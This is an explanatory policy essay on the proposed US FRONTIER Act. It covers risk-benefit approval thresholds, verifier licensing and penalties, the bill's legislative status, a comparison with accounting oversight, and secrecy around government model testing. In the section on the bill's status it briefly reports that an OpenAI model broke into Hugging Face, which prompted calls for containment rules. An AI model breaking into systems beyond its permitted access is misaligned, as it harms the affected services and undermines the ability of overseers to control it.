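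Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits worth $40 billion and has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, less than the benefits, so the model passes. It would pass with any risk below 4%, or below 8% if the developer forecast twice the benefits. The maximum acceptable risk therefore depends on a benefit estimate that relies heavily on the developer's own information.

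The definition also doesn't require cheap improvements. A $200 million safeguard that cut the risk from 1% to 0.1% would reduce expected losses by $9 billion, but the developer could meet the definition without it because the benefits already outweigh the risk. British nuclear operators would probably have to add such a safeguard, because they must reduce risks in the middle range as far as is reasonably practicable.

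Weighing benefits against risks is a sensible way to approve medicines, and a useful AI model may well justify more risk than a useless one. But a patient who takes a drug gets both the benefit and the risk, while the people who profit from an AI model may not be the ones harmed if it causes a disaster. A better rule would still weigh benefits against risks, but would also set a fixed upper limit on risk and require developers to adopt any safeguard whose benefit clearly exceeds its cost.

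#### When a verifier loses its licence

The government must revoke a verifier's licence on several grounds, including a materially misleading plan, loss of independence from the industry, and methods that technology has made obsolete. It must also revoke the licence if models the verifier approved turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier shows that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to carry it out.

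The threat of losing their licence gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems, which may offset some of the pressure to please customers. It is also their main reason to be careful, because the bill lets victims of a catastrophe sue them only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. But the threat is weakened by what the government must show to revoke a licence on this ground. It has to find that a model's risks outweighed its benefits, and a verifier can dispute that for as long as nothing has gone wrong.

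#### What happens to a developer that fails

Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a very large developer can face a fine for not hiring a verifier, not giving it access, not responding to its report or misrepresenting its response, but the list doesn't include having inadequate safeguards. A developer that receives a bad report must describe what it has done or intends to do about it, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. If the verifier says it isn't, the developer must report that opinion to the government, but it doesn't have to publish it and doesn't automatically have to stop. The government must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and those could close the gap.

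The Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model that poses an "imminent" catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding. Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day. But the more likely case is a model whose safeguards are too weak when no disaster is imminent.

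The ordinary fine of up to $1 million a day would hurt some developers much more than others. A developer that barely qualifies as very large earns about $4.6 million a day, so the fine could take 22% of its revenue. A developer with $20 billion in annual sales earns about $55 million a day and would lose less than 2%.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind it is aimed at. One national rule would spare companies conflicting demands, but if that rule turned out to be weak, a state could not add a stricter audit.

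#### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act is still a proposal. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it went to two House committees on 23 July. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that in August a cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee to debate and amend the bill in September. After OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, he also wanted to add rules on containing models.

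On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Her revisions include having the government assign evaluators. That would deal with the biggest weakness in the July version, because a developer could no longer look for the verifier with the easiest methods. How well it works will depend on details such as who pays, how many evaluators are available and whether a developer can refuse one.

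Assignment would also give the government more to do. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong essay, argues that the July version of the bill does little to set up the office that would carry it out. The new official in charge would have 180 days to write the rules for frameworks, for verifiers and for judging when a model or framework has changed significantly. The largest developers would not need a verifier until a year after the first verifier with room for a client was licensed. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and the government used all 180 days, assessments would not become compulsory before the middle of 2028.

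### Separate the rule-writer from the auditor

American accounting divides the work more thoroughly. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body, writes the rules that listed companies must follow in their accounts. Audit firms check whether the accounts follow them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the audit firms and can punish them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, oversees both boards. Listed companies fund both boards through compulsory fees, so a company can't stop funding a rule-writer it dislikes.

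Companies still choose and pay their auditors, although since the Enron scandal a committee of independent directors has had to do the hiring. In about 46% of the audits that the oversight board's staff inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. People know about these failures because the three jobs are separate, though separating them clearly doesn't guarantee good audits.

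The FRONTIER Act follows a different idea, which King traces to the "regulatory markets" that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed in 2023. The government would set the objectives, and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best way to meet them. Fathom, an organisation that welcomed the bill, describes its aim as a competitive marketplace of independent verifiers.

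In such a market, the verifier both writes the detailed test and applies it. A developer that finds a lenient verifier therefore gets easier rules as well as easier enforcement, whereas a company that finds a lenient accountant still has to follow the same accounting rules as everyone else. On the other hand, nobody knows yet which AI safety tests work best, and a single rule-writer could settle on the wrong ones. Accountants have had generations to agree on what good accounts look like.

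It should be possible for verifiers to compete on methods but not leniency if the government sets one pass mark and one sufficiency criterion for all of them. Once a year, it could give every verifier the same model with several hidden weaknesses and publish how many each one found. Developers could then choose a verifier for its speed or price, but everyone would know how many weaknesses it tended to miss.

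### When the government keeps the standard secret

A standard that the developer cannot change doesn't help outsiders who can't find out what it is. In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in November that the Trump administration was refusing to release information about this testing framework.

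Officials have good reasons to keep some of the tests secret. Publishing the questions they use to probe a model's knowledge of weapons would help attackers, as well as developers who wanted to train for the test. But officials could keep the questions secret and still publish who sets the pass mark, what happens to a model that fails, and who can change the rules.

While those terms stay secret, a developer can't know what it has to achieve, and officials could be stricter with a company they dislike or more lenient with one they favour. A customer who hears that a model went through government testing doesn't know whether it passed, or whether it was possible to fail.
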